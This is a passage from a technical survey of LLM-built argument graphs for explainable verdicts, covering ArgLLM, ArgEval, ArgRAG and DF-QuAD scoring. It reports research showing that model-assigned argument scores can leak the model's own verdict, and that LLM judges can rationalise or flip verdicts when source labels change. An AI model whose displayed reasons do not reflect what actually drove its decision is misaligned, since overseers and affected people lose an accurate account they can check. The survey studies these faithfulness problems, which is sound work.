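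When the root score and the arguments favour the same answer, DF-QuAD always returns that answer, so the claims on which they disagree show which one decides the verdict. For these claims, researchers could count how often the full graph returns the answer the arguments favour, and how often it is correct when it does.

Mixtral's net gain of 20 claims could mean that the arguments corrected 20 verdicts and made no correct ones wrong, leaving the direct answer in place on the other 480 of the 500 claims. It could also mean that they corrected 60 verdicts and made 40 correct ones wrong. They would then have changed a fifth of all verdicts, but only 60% of those changes would have been right. Accuracy is the same in both cases, but someone who wants to know why ArgLLM reached a particular verdict would need to know which case occurred.

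Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, make a related comparison for individual arguments. They gave four models from 2024 the text of debates without the links between arguments and asked them to rank the arguments by strength. They then compared these rankings with those from an older relative of DF-QuAD that used the links. On short online debates, the average correlation was 0.11 with a plain prompt and 0.46 with the best one, where 1 would mean identical rankings. A formula can therefore produce quite different results from a model given the same arguments. But these debates had about 13 arguments each, many of them interacting, while a small ArgLLM graph has only two arguments besides the claim, which leaves much less opportunity for the formula's result to differ from the model's.

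Even if the three verdicts agreed on every claim, the arguments and the direct answer might rest on different information. A further test would group claims with the same root score, say 0.8, and check whether those with stronger supporting arguments are true more often. If they are, the argument scores contain information that the direct answer lacks. Otherwise, the arguments add nothing about the truth of a claim beyond what is already in the root score.

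## Whether the scores measure what their labels say

Setting the root's initial score to 0.5 keeps the model's direct answer out of that score, but the answer can still affect the root through the arguments' scores. Researchers who study image classifiers have encountered the same problem and found ways to measure it.

### Concepts that carry the answer

A concept bottleneck model classifies an image in two steps. Given a photograph of a bird, a neural network first estimates how likely the bird is to have each of a list of named features, or concepts, such as a red wing or a long beak. A second component then predicts the species from those estimates alone. If the estimate for the beak is wrong, a user can correct it, and the prediction may change. An argument graph has much the same design, with arguments in place of features and DF-QuAD in place of the second component.

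A concept score can contain information that its label doesn't describe. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues in which a model classified handwritten digits as odd or even. The model had only two concepts, "this is a 3" and "this is a 4", and both were false for every image because the data contained no 3s or 4s. A model that relied on the concepts' meaning should have been right half the time, but this one was right about 69% of the time. A 9 may look slightly more like a 4 than a 2 does, and the second component, which predicts the answer from the scores, had learned to use such small differences. When Lockhart and colleagues ran a similar test and rounded every score to 0 or 1, accuracy fell from 67% to 51%.

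Researchers call this leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define it by comparing each estimate with the true value of the concept. An estimate leaks if it reveals more about the label than the true value would:

leakage = (I(estimate; label) − I(true value; label)) / H(label), or 0 if this is negative

H is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, and I is how much learning the estimate or the true value reduces that uncertainty.

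One of their toy tasks has two yes-or-no concepts, and the label is "yes" if either concept is present. If all four combinations are equally common, the label is "yes" three-quarters of the time, so its uncertainty is 0.81 bits. The label is certain when concept 1 is present, but "yes" and "no" are equally likely when it is absent. On average, knowing the true value of concept 1 removes 0.31 bits, or 38% of the uncertainty.

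Suppose the model's estimate for concept 1 is 0.9 when concept 1 is present, 0.4 when only concept 2 is present, and 0.1 when neither is. Every estimate is on the correct side of 0.5, so the model identifies concept 1 perfectly. But the label is always "no" when the estimate is 0.1 and always "yes" when it is 0.4 or 0.9, so this estimate alone determines the label. Leakage is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. The difference between 0.1 and 0.4 records whether concept 2 is present, so 0.4 does not mean a 40% chance that concept 1 is present. Parisini and colleagues found this kind of pattern in models they had trained mainly to get the label right. The estimates for concept 1 were distributed more like the label than like the concept.

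*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) measures leakage slightly differently, as how much better one can predict the label from the true and estimated concepts together than from the true concepts alone. Both measures need the concepts' true values. Nobody has a true value for the strength of the health argument, so neither measure applies directly to an argument graph.

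The causes of leakage do carry over to a system that learns its base scores from verdicts. Parisini and colleagues found more leakage when training put little weight on the concepts, when estimates could take finer values than the concepts themselves, when the list of concepts was incomplete, and when the second component was too simple for the task. A system that learns from verdicts has no correct base scores to learn from, its scores can take any value between 0 and 1, and a few one-sentence arguments rarely cover everything relevant. DF-QuAD is also quite a simple formula, which can't, for example, represent two supporting arguments that count only if both hold.

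### The case for allowing leakage

Some researchers think leakage can be useful. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, points out that lists of concepts are usually incomplete. If the list omits scales, for example, a model restricted to it will struggle to recognise reptiles, so an accurate model has to get the missing information from somewhere else.

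Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model retains the information about the label that the listed concepts leave out, and stores its information about each listed concept separately. A user can then correct a concept without destroying the additional information. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga penalises the model during training for giving a wrong label when all the concepts are set to their true values.

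The main example is a bird classifier with only 22 named concepts, plus 500 unnamed numbers that can carry other information. It identified the species 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for a model without leakage. It judged the named concepts about equally well and improved more when users made corrections. On average, its five most heavily weighted inputs for each species included 4.3 of the five that the other model used. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a partial explanation from an accurate model is better than one from an inaccurate model, since neither can explain everything when concepts are missing.

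That is a reasonable argument for bird classifiers, but the comparison of weights is less reassuring than it looks, because five hundred unnamed numbers could matter a lot together even if none of their weights is in the top five. The gain of 26 percentage points suggests that they did. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts that some leaky models stop responding properly to corrections, and that the worry about models exploiting spurious cues is legitimate.

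Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues agree that leakage isn't always harmful, but think one must know where the extra information comes from before calling it benign (*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, 2026). The best classifier they trained on the human annotations for each bird photograph identified the species 37.5% of the time, while the reported accuracy of widely used concept models is over 70%. The annotations are noisy, so 37.5% is not a strict ceiling. But when they made a network estimate each concept from a small patch of the photograph, the accuracy they could recover from the concept estimates fell from 72% to 43%. Even then, the network often estimated concepts about the wings and tail from patches showing the head.

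The defence works less well for argument graphs because it depends on keeping the extra information separate, and a base score is a single number. If a nurse lowers the health argument from 0.8 to 0.6, she can't tell whether she has corrected an overrated argument or removed part of the model's own answer about the verdict. An estimated root score is closer to benign leakage, since it puts the model's own answer in a place labelled for it. With the root fixed at 0.5, any information the model has beyond its written arguments can affect the verdict only through how many arguments it writes and how it scores them.

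### Training scores on verdicts

Inference-time argumentation, a 2026 system by Freedman and colleagues, adds the training that ArgLLM lacks. It has an argument writer and a scoring model, both based on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The writer lists any number of arguments for and against a claim, but no arguments about those arguments.

The scoring model reads a prompt containing the claim, one argument, and whether that argument supports or attacks the claim. A small added network converts the language model's internal state into a base score. The root again starts at 0.5. The program outputs "false" if the root's final strength is one-third or below, "true" if it is two-thirds or above, and "uncertain" in between.

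Freedman and colleagues train the scoring model in two stages. They first teach the added network to reproduce the scores that Qwen3-8B gives when prompted for them. Then they let the whole scoring model change, and train it on claims whose correct labels are known. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

loss = (final strength − target)²

The target is 1 for a true claim, 0.5 for an uncertain one and 0 for a false one. Since no one supplies correct base scores, the program works backwards through DF-QuAD to find how a small change in each score would affect the loss, and adjusts the scoring model accordingly.

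In the milk example, the traditional-remedy argument scored 0.4 and the missing-studies argument 0.7, which put the claim at 0.35. If the correct label is "false", the loss is 0.35², or about 0.12. A small increase in the traditional-remedy score raises the loss at a rate of 0.35, and a small increase in the missing-studies score lowers it at the same rate. Training therefore lowers the traditional-remedy score and raises the missing-studies score. If the label were "true", training would move both scores in the opposite direction, at the higher rate of 0.65, even though the wording of the two arguments would be the same.

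The loss for a false claim reaches zero only when the combined attack is 1 and every supporting argument scores 0, however good those arguments are. A scoring model would therefore achieve zero loss on false claims if it ignored the arguments, recognised which claims were false, and scored their supporters 0 and their attackers 1. Such a model would be a dominant selector of the kind Jacovi and Goldberg described.

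The loss also can't determine the individual scores. With one argument on each side, the final strength depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give the root a strength of 0.6, and so do 0.5 and 0.3, or 0.2 and 0. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in systems that apply fixed rules to a neural network's output. A system supervised only on the final label can get it right while its symbols mean something other than their names, as with the car that represents pedestrians as red lights. Marconato and colleagues call these solutions reasoning shortcuts and stress that label accuracy alone can't reveal them.

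Some overlap between score and verdict is still proper, because a base score is meant to reflect whether the argument is true, and true claims should tend to have better arguments in their favour. Leakage is only the part of the score that the argument's own merits don't explain.

Freedman and colleagues add two optional losses that concern the arguments themselves. One penalises the scoring model for giving different scores to paraphrases of the same argument. The other uses sets of four arguments ranked by quality, and penalises the model unless each argument scores at least 0.1 above every weaker one.

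Reinforcement learning trains the writer separately, while the scoring model stays fixed. For each claim, the writer produces two sets of arguments, and the program computes a verdict from each. A set gets 100 points if the claim's strength falls in the correct range. Otherwise the reward decreases with the distance from that range, to a minimum of −100. Output that the program can't read gets −1000. Training makes the writer more likely to produce whichever set got the higher reward. This reward depends on the verdict too, so the writer could increase it with better arguments or just by listing more arguments on the correct side.

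Freedman and colleagues claim "procedural faithfulness" for the result, which covers only the step from graph to verdict, and they state that the arguments may be incomplete or incorrect. This claim is careful and true, but it would hold even if the scoring model's scores did not depend on the content of the arguments.

### When the number of arguments decides

As a baseline, Freedman and colleagues gave every argument a score of 0.5, whatever it said. The verdict then depends only on how many arguments the writer lists. With m supporters and n attackers, DF-QuAD gives

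final strength = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.5ⁿ − 0.5ᵐ)

Two supporters against one attacker give a score of 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.625, so the verdict is "uncertain". Three supporters against one attacker give 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.125) = 0.6875, so the verdict is "true". With two attackers, the verdict cannot be "true", because no number of supporters can raise the claim's score above 0.625.

This baseline was right on 55.5% of 750 test claims. The claims were split almost evenly between the three labels, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time. Scoring the arguments with Qwen3-8B raised accuracy only to 58.5%, so most of the advantage over guessing came from the number of arguments on each side. The writer determines how many arguments to list, so those numbers reflect its assessment of the claim.

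Again, part of this is legitimate, since a true claim may well have more good arguments for it. But a reader who sees 0.5 beside every argument would probably conclude that the system had rated them equally strong, when the verdict depended on how many there were. The effect also varies between models. With Google's Gemma-4-E4B, constant scores gave 40.4% and prompted scores 49.2%, so the scores contributed more.

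### Accuracy and the ranking test

Training on verdicts produced a larger gain. The table shows accuracy on the 750 claims and on AVeriTeC, a set of 1,746 real-world claims. The AVeriTeC figures give each label equal weight. The last column shows how closely the scores followed an expected order of argument quality, where 1 means perfect agreement. Swapping two adjacent arguments in a list of four lowers the figure from 1 to 0.8.

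| System | 750 claims | AVeriTeC | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, untrained | 0.635 | 0.454 | – |
| Direct answer, fine-tuned | 0.659 | 0.446 | – |
| Graph, every score 0.5 | 0.555 | 0.405 | – |
| Graph, prompted scores | 0.585 | 0.406 | 0.878 |
| Graph, scorer trained on GPT-5's arguments | 0.677 | 0.460 | 0.709 |
| The same, with the two extra losses | 0.584 | 0.466 | 0.921 |
| Graph, scorer trained on Qwen's arguments | 0.588 | 0.415 | 0.525 |
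| The same, with the two extra losses | 0.590 | 0.471 | 0.944 |

The best trained scorer clearly beat prompted scores. Its lead over the fine-tuned direct answer is within the margin of error, but even matching a direct answer improves on earlier graphs with a fixed root. Nearly all of the gain came from training on verdicts, since the same scorer's accuracy was only 0.588 after the first stage. Training the writer with reinforcement learning made little difference. With prompted scores, accuracy rose from 0.585 to 0.591, and with the best scorer it fell slightly, from 0.677 to 0.668.

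The scorer with the most accurate verdicts ranked arguments worse than an untrained model that just outputs a percentage. When Freedman and colleagues added the extra losses, ranking rose to 0.921 and accuracy fell back to 0.584. We would expect this if the scores had been conveying the scorer's answer about the claim, and the extra losses had made it rate the arguments instead.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that noise in the synthetic data may partly explain the weaker ranking. GPT-5 wrote each list of four arguments from strongest to weakest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then ranked each list twice from a random order, and Freedman and colleagues kept only the lists where it reproduced GPT-5's order both times. Random errors in this order would lower every scorer's agreement with it, but prompted scores agreed at 0.878 and the scorers with extra losses did even better, so noise in the test can't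 explain much of the fall to 0.709.

A shared bias is more plausible. GPT-5 and Claude may judge arguments by similar standards, and Qwen3-8B may too. A scorer trained on verdicts might have learned that some polished arguments are poor evidence, and it would then correctly depart from the expected order. The scorers with extra losses had trained on lists made by the same method as the test lists, so their high figures partly reflect having learned GPT-5's standard of quality.

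Prompted scores may also be less reliable than 0.878 suggests. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) had models rate arguments that earlier studies had classed as strong or weak, and the ratings mostly did not match those classes. Jin and colleagues try to make such scores more meaningful by averaging separate ratings for relevance, evidence and logic, and by excluding scores of exactly 0 and 1. A reader could then see which of the three ratings was low, but the model's answer could still affect all of them.

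The ranking test is also poorly suited to finding leakage, because every argument in a list concerns the same claim and takes the same side. If the scorer added 0.2 to every supporter of a claim it judged true, their order would stay the same, so a ranking result of 0.921 is compatible with a lot of leakage. Leakage could lower the result if the scorer pushed every supporter of a claim it judged false close to 0, leaving tiny differences to determine the order. Freedman and colleagues don't report the individual scores that would show this.

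Better ranking does not always reduce accuracy. For the scorer trained on Qwen's arguments, the extra losses raised ranking from 0.525 to 0.944 and left accuracy on the 750 claims unchanged. On AVeriTeC, they improved accuracy for both scorers. When Freedman and colleagues retrained the best scorer with quadratic energy in place of DF-QuAD, its accuracy was 0.681 without the extra losses and 0.680 with them. The nine-point drop occurred with one scorer, one formula and one set of claims, so it is weak evidence that accurate verdicts depended on leakage.

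In the set of 750 claims, the true and false claims come from StrategyClaim, while the uncertain ones come from a collection of debate topics. A scorer that is given the claim could learn to assign middling scores to claims that sound debatable, without weighing their arguments. The direct baselines could use the same cue, so it doesn't make the comparison with them unfair, but it makes accuracy a poor guide to what the argument scores measure.

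A more direct test could adapt a method from *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), which retrains models after shuffling the concept labels among the images, so that the labels carry no information about the image or its class. A model that still classifies images well above chance must be getting its information some other way. For argument graphs, researchers could give the trained scorer each claim with arguments written for unrelated claims, keeping one on each side. Irrelevant arguments should score close to 0 and leave the root near 0.5. If the verdicts were still mostly correct, the scores would be based on the claim in the scorer's prompt. The current results show that training on verdicts changed what the scores measure, but a test like this is needed to show how much of the change is leakage.

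### A claim and its negation

Scores can also fail to match their labels by contradicting one another. If a final strength is supposed to be the chance that a claim is true, the strengths of the claim and its negation should add up to 1. DF-QuAD ensures this if the graph for the negation uses the same arguments and scores, with supporters and attackers exchanged, and its root starts at 1 minus the original root score. In the medication case, telling the doctor has a final strength of 0.6 and not telling has 0.4. Any mismatch must come from the model writing different arguments or giving different scores when someone rephrases the question.

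Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, tested whether the strengths of a claim and its negation add up to 1, using seven models and up to 400 uncertain claims. They used the version of ArgLLM that estimates the root score and has two layers of arguments. On average, the total was off by more than 0.15 in 59.9% of cases. For example, a claim and its negation could both finish at 0.6, so that ArgLLM calls both true. The rate was slightly higher when the models gave a probability directly (64.0%) or used chain of thought (64.6%).

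The results behind this average varied by model. With GPT-4o, the strongest model tested, ArgLLM missed by more than 0.15 in 51% of cases, compared with 46% for direct answers. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ArgLLM, because Freedman and Toni averaged five answers for each of the other methods but ran ArgLLM only once. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent.

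A model could pass this test by giving every claim 50%, so Freedman and Toni also compared each claim with a narrower version and a broader one. For example, the claim that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people must be less likely than the claim that their average is at least as high. ArgLLM gave the narrower claim a lower strength in 58% of pairs and the broader claim a higher one in 73%, almost the same rates as direct answers. With GPT-4o mini, it did better than direct answers on both, at 69% against 63% for narrower claims and 84% against 77% for broader ones. Even with that model, narrowing a claim failed to lower its strength in almost a third of pairs.

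## Ways to open the graph-building step to inspection

ArgLLM's language model writes and scores every argument after it has read the case, so anything in the case can affect the scores. ArgEval, the brain-tumour system, does most of this work before it receives a patient's case.

### Building the graph before the case arrives

*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* applies ArgEval to glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model lists the treatments mentioned in 67 passages from four clinical guidelines. It finds 179, and the designers keep nine common ones. For each treatment, the model writes arguments for and against recommending it and describes the patients each argument applies to. It then scores the arguments with the relevant passages in its prompt, and turns each description into a condition that a program can test.

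When a patient arrives, the model only reads the case description and fills in a form with entries such as age, tumour grade and whether safe removal is possible. The program deletes every argument whose condition the patient doesn't meet, along with any arguments beneath it, and applies DF-QuAD to the rest.

The designers' example is an 85-year-old man with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. His Karnofsky score, which measures everyday functioning, is 90 out of 100. The published graph for surgery has four arguments and a root score of 0.5.

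| Argument about surgery | Score | Applies if |
|---|---|---|
| For: patients survive longer after complete removal | 0.8 | Grade 4, safe removal possible, Karnofsky score 70 to 100 |
| For: surgery is the standard first treatment | 0.8 | Grade 4, safe removal possible |
| Against: do a biopsy instead if the tumour's location makes removal unsafe | 0.88 | Critical brain area involved, or Karnofsky score 49 or below |
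| Against: trials in elderly patients show no survival advantage over biopsy | 0.7 | Grade 4, age 65 or over |

The form says that safe removal is impossible and that the tumour involves a critical area. Both supporting arguments drop out and both attacking arguments stay:

combined attack = 1 − (1 − 0.88) × (1 − 0.7) = 0.964

final strength = 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.964 = 0.018

ArgEval therefore advises against surgery, with a score of about 0.02. With no supporting arguments left, any attacking argument scored above 0 would put surgery below 0.5, so the recommendation depends almost entirely on the conditions, which a doctor can read.

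If the form recorded that safe removal was possible, both supporters would apply. Their combined strength would be 0.96, and surgery's final score would be 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.004 = 0.498. Small changes in the scores could then change the result, since lowering the 0.88 to 0.86 would put surgery just above 0.5. Nobody has explained why the model produced 0.88. Building the graph in advance therefore helps most when the conditions leave arguments on only one side, and helps less when a patient has strong arguments on both.

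This second calculation also reveals a mistake in the graph. The argument with a score of 0.88 is about patients whose tumours surgeons can't safely remove, but its condition tests for a critical brain area or a low Karnofsky score, not whether safe removal is possible. The argument therefore stays active for a patient its wording doesn't describe. Without it, surgery's final score would be 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.96 − 0.7) = 0.63.

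Another possible fault is that a missing Karnofsky score could switch on the argument against surgery. ArgEval stores conditions in JSON Schema, a standard format for checking data, in which a test on a missing entry counts as passed unless the schema lists that entry as required. The published condition lists no required entries, so it would be met if the model left the score off the form, unless another part of the program prevents this.

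These are ordinary bugs that people can find by reading the condition beside the sentence, and one fix then corrects the bug for every patient.

### What the form still hides

The only parts still unexplained are the scores, which are the same for every patient, and how the model fills in the form. It can copy some entries, such as the patient's age, but others require medical judgement. For example, the description of the 85-year-old doesn't mention whether surgeons could safely remove the tumour, so the model has to infer this from the tumour's location.

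In the designers' own test, the model failed to make this inference for this patient, and surgery scored 0.51. They clarified two entries on the form, stating for example that safe removal is impossible if the tumour infiltrates deep structures such as the thalamus. The score then fell to 0.02. (With the four published arguments, no combination of answers to those two entries gives 0.51, so the graph in the test probably contained others.)

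A clinician could have caught this error by reading the form, without knowing how language models work. That is much easier than judging whether an argument should get 0.8 or 0.6.

The design also limits what can influence the decision. Because the model scores the arguments before it knows anything about the patient, an old conviction can't raise an argument's score. An irrelevant detail can affect the recommendation only by changing an entry on the form, which someone can check against the medical record.

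The designers' test cases could be used to check this. They wrote 360 short case descriptions covering every combination of four ages, five Karnofsky scores, three tumour locations, three genetic test results, and two sexes. The descriptions form 180 pairs that differ only in sex. Sex should make no difference to treatment, so the model should fill in every other entry identically within each pair. The designers don't report this comparison.

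A graph built in advance can respond only to facts that someone anticipated. If a home-care assistant's graph had no condition for a doctor telling the patient to stop taking the pills, the argument about protecting the patient's health would remain active even after a doctor did so. ArgLLM's model reads the case before generating arguments, so it could at least include the doctor's instruction in one.

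### Accuracy without seeing the patient

The designers compared ArgEval's scores with 3,240 reference labels, one for each combination of patient and treatment. The labels came from rules that an oncologist helped write and also reviewed. The designers tested two open-weight models. They also adapted ArgLLM to build a new graph for each combination, so the model reads the case before writing and scoring arguments. The table gives averages calculated from the published results. "Label match" is the share of scores in the right range. "Ranking" measures how well the order of treatments agrees with the reference order, and its best possible value is 1.

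| System | Label match, fixed root | Label match, estimated root | Ranking, fixed root | Ranking, estimated root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArgEval, gpt-oss-20b | 0.760 | 0.588 | 0.923 | 0.925 |
| ArgEval, Qwen3-30B | 0.853 | 0.722 | 0.967 | 0.908 |
| Adapted ArgLLM, gpt-oss-20b | 0.865 | 0.844 | 0.968 | 0.971 |
| Adapted ArgLLM, Qwen3-30B | 0.850 | 0.832 | 0.974 | 0.981 |

When asked directly for a score, gpt-oss-20b matched 87.8% of the labels and Qwen3-30B matched 86.3%. The best version of ArgEval matched 88.2%, so a graph written without knowledge of the patient can do as well as a model given the whole case. But even with a fixed root, ArgEval's versions ranged from 69% to 88%, probably because a flaw in a general graph affects every patient.

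Estimating the root lowered ArgEval's label match in all eight comparisons, by an average of 15 points. ArgEval's model estimates the root before it is given the patient's details, so the estimate can only reflect how suitable the treatment is in general. Surgery may deserve a high score in general and still be wrong for this man. When the adapted ArgLLM estimated the root with the patient's details in the prompt, label match fell by only about two points.

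The designers' measure of label match probably exaggerates the harm. They counted "recommended" as correct for scores from 0.5 to 1, "maybe recommended" from 0.25 to 0.75, and "not recommended" from 0 to 0.5. A score of exactly 0.5 falls in all three ranges, so a program that gave every treatment 0.5 would match every label. With a fixed root, a treatment stays at exactly 0.5 when no arguments apply, and so counts as correct whatever its label. With an estimated root of 0.8, it would count as correct only if the label was "recommended".

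The ranking results don't have this problem, and they show a smaller effect. Estimating the root made ArgEval's rankings worse in six of eight comparisons, but with gpt-oss-20b it made no difference on average.

### Taking the arguments from documents

A model that writes its own arguments can also invent facts. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a search program to retrieve five or ten passages about a claim and treats those passages as the arguments. A language model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. *ArgRAG* discards the irrelevant passages, and the model then labels which of the rest support or contradict one another. The claim and every argument start with a strength of 0.5. *ArgRAG* updates these strengths using quadratic energy, and because links between passages run in both directions, it repeats the updates until the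 strengths settle.

This removes two of the critics' worries. The model can't make up an argument, since each one is a passage a reader can look up. It can't build a verdict into the base scores either, because it doesn't assign any. The model's reasons for choosing each label remain hidden, but a reader can check a label by comparing the passage with the claim.

The labels have a lot of influence, though. If the program ignores links between passages, the claim scores 0.5 or above exactly when at least as many passages support it as contradict it. The formula is then a majority vote, with ties counting as true. Zhu and colleagues report that this version was more accurate than asking the model directly, and that adding the links between passages improved accuracy further, mainly on political claims.

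In their example, the claim is that coffee improves cognitive performance. Two passages support it, one contradicts it, and its final score is 0.67. If the model had labelled the supporting passage about caffeine speeding up reactions as irrelevant, the score would have been exactly 0.5. The graph would then show one passage on each side, with no sign of the third. Such a system should therefore display the passages it discards as well as those it uses.

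Uniform scores also treat every source alike. The political passages came from Reddit, where a careful post and a false rumour would both start at 0.5. Using the search program's relevance scores instead lowered accuracy. Zhu and colleagues let users change the scores and show that rating the caffeine passage 0.1 and the contradicting passage 0.9 would lower the claim to 0.46.

ArgRAG's accuracy is better evidence for argument graphs than ArgLLM's. ArgLLM with a fixed root was usually less accurate than using the model's own confidence. With ten passages and GPT-4.1 mini, ArgRAG judged 89.8% of health claims correctly, compared with 83.8% for the model alone and 67.0% when the model read the passages and answered directly. On political claims, the figures were 80.4%, 72.5% and 71.6%.

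The gain suggests that the labels carry information the direct answer lacks. But the model could also be labelling passages to fit the answer it would give without them, and the gain may come from sampling that answer several times, once per passage. Replacing the passages with unrelated ones would help distinguish these explanations, since a model that labels passages by their content would label them all irrelevant.

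When every passage is irrelevant, ArgRAG asks the language model for a direct answer, so there is no graph to explain the verdict. The main accuracy figures combine these cases with those ArgRAG decided from a graph.

For large graphs, Zhu and colleagues also generate short explanations that name the strongest argument on each side. One example says the contradicting passage is rejected because of "Evidence 2", a passage about coffee and attention. But according to the published strengths, only "Evidence 1", the caffeine passage, attacks the contradicting passage. If Evidence 2 also attacked it, its final strength would be near 0.2 instead of the published 0.39. The mistake is small, but it shows that a summary of a faithful graph can be wrong. The graph is useful here because anyone with its numbers can find the error.

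Systems that keep model-assigned scores could use one model to write the arguments and another to score them, as *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) suggests. The model that writes the arguments could then no longer set the scores to produce a particular verdict, but the scoring model still could if it can see the claim.

### Correcting a verdict without explaining it

*ArgLLM-App* leaves the graph-building step as it is and lets people correct the result. Users can change any argument's base score with a slider, add arguments, or upload documents, and the program recalculates the verdict.

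Suppose a nurse thinks that the health argument in the medication case should score 0.5 instead of 0.8. She moves the slider, the root falls from 0.6 to 0.45, and the assistant doesn't tell the doctor. She has changed the decision, but she still doesn't know why the model chose 0.8. If the patient's old conviction had raised the score, the slider wouldn't reveal it, and the model might raise the score for the next patient with a conviction too.

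Yin and colleagues' method of adjusting link weights shows how correcting a verdict differs from explaining it. Each weight is between 0 and 1 and multiplies the strength that passes along the link. They prove that changing the weights can give the root any strength between a minimum and a maximum, which are 0.2 and 0.9 in the medication case. To bring the root to 0.3, someone could reduce the weight of the health argument to a quarter, or remove that argument's influence and reduce the weight of the confidentiality argument to two-thirds. Both edits produce the same verdict, but they imply different accounts of what was wrong.

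Yin and colleagues tested their program on randomly generated graphs of 10 to 100 arguments and reached the target strength every time. The program would reach a bad target just as reliably, so its success can't show that the original verdict was wrong or that the new one is right.

The ArgEval paper corrects a verdict in much the same way. For the 85-year-old patient, the system scored a high dose of radiotherapy at 0.51, although the reference labels said it was unsuitable. Four arguments supported the treatment, with scores from 0.87 to 0.93, and two attacked it, with scores of 0.85 and 0.8. The correction lowered all four supporters to 0.75 and raised the attackers to 0.97 and 0.9. With DF-QuAD, these changes lower the treatment's score from about 0.515 to 0.4995, just below the threshold.

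They chose these numbers to get the answer they already wanted. Nothing in the four supporting sentences explains why they should all now score 0.75. Still, the change helped with more than one patient. Together with the clarified form entries, it raised label match across all 360 cases from 0.801 to 0.878 and the ranking measure from 0.965 to 0.978. ArgEval keeps corrections for later patients, whereas a change made in ArgLLM applies only to the graph the user is viewing.

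That is a good reason to let experts contest these graphs, but contesting can't replace explanation. A person who moves a slider needs an opinion about the right score or verdict. A patient who wants to know whether the assistant treated him fairly may not have an opinion about either, and an explanation is supposed to help him form one.

The displayed strengths can also make contesting harder. The formula in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* converts the base score of an argument with no supporters or attackers into a strength between 0.50 and 0.73. A user who lowered such an argument's base score to 0 would still see a strength of 0.50. The paper recommends checking this behaviour against published requirements for such formulas.

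There seems to be no published study of people contesting argument graphs of this kind. ArgLLM-App is a demonstration, Yin and colleagues used synthetic graphs, and the ArgEval paper leaves user studies to future work. The nearest evidence comes from *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025). Participants who could interact with explanations of how a different input would change the result reported more trust and better understanding than those given static explanations. But people can trust a bad explanation and feel that they understand it. A more useful study would measure how often people found errors planted in some graphs, and how often they wrongly changed graphs that were already correct.

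### Testing the step from outside

Researchers can also study the graph-building step by changing its input and observing the output. The hint experiments on chains of thought used this method, which is easier to apply to argument graphs because their scores are numbers.

Suppose the home-care assistant's model can read an old email in which the patient says he hates being reported. A researcher could fix the wording of the health and confidentiality arguments, then have the model score them with and without the email. If the email lowers the health argument's score from 0.8 to 0.55, the root's score falls from 0.6 to 0.475 and the assistant keeps quiet. If repeated runs show that the change is larger than the model's usual random variation, the email must have caused it, since the wording stayed the same. No argument mentions the email, so the graph omits something that decided the verdict.

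The influence might be reasonable, since a patient's wishes matter, but the graph should include them as an argument. The researcher could then run the same test on the writing stage by checking whether the email changes which arguments the model produces.

A complementary test is to give a trained scorer arguments from unrelated claims. If a researcher replaces a sentence about a patient's health with one about the weather and the score stays near 0.8, the score doesn't measure the argument's strength.

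Nobody seems to have published results from either test on argument graphs. The nearest evidence comes from language models that judge other texts, a task similar to scoring an argument.

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked a model to judge whether proposed replies in medical conversations met a given criterion. For each of 493 conversations, they wrote one reply to satisfy the criterion and another to violate it. The judge should have passed one and failed the other, but it did so in only 37.7% of cases. When they kept the reply and reversed the criterion, the verdict changed as it should in 16.8% of cases for replies from one model and 32.2% for replies from another.

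The judge in these tests was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and another small model wrote the altered texts. Some replies may not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended, despite a manual check by Bagaria and colleagues. A leading model would probably do much better. Still, the results show that a judge's output can look like an assessment of a text while depending only weakly on what the text says.

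### When judges rationalise

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) changed only the information around a text. Five small open-weight models compared pairs of summaries of the same document. In most of the experiments, a single language model had paraphrased both summaries, so neither was really better. The researchers labelled one summary as written by a language model and the other as written by an older program, swapped the labels, or replaced them with impressive but meaningless badges.

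Some judges gave a verdict and a short explanation straight away. In one test, these judges gave a verdict on two summaries with swapped labels, then learned the true labels. They changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases, although the text of both summaries stayed the same.

Tapwal and colleagues also tried a procedure that resembles ArgLLM's. The judge first wrote notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the text in support. It then had to base its scores on these notes alone, without changing them. Revealing the true labels then changed only 5% to 22% of verdicts. This is encouraging for argument graphs, whose models also write before they score, but it shows that writing first reduces the influence of labels without removing it.

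Some of the improvement probably came from ties. Judges that answered immediately almost never called two equivalent summaries equal, while those that wrote notes first did so in 82% to 94% of cases. A tie was correct for these pairs, and it also left less room for a label to change the verdict. The procedure might help less when one text is better.

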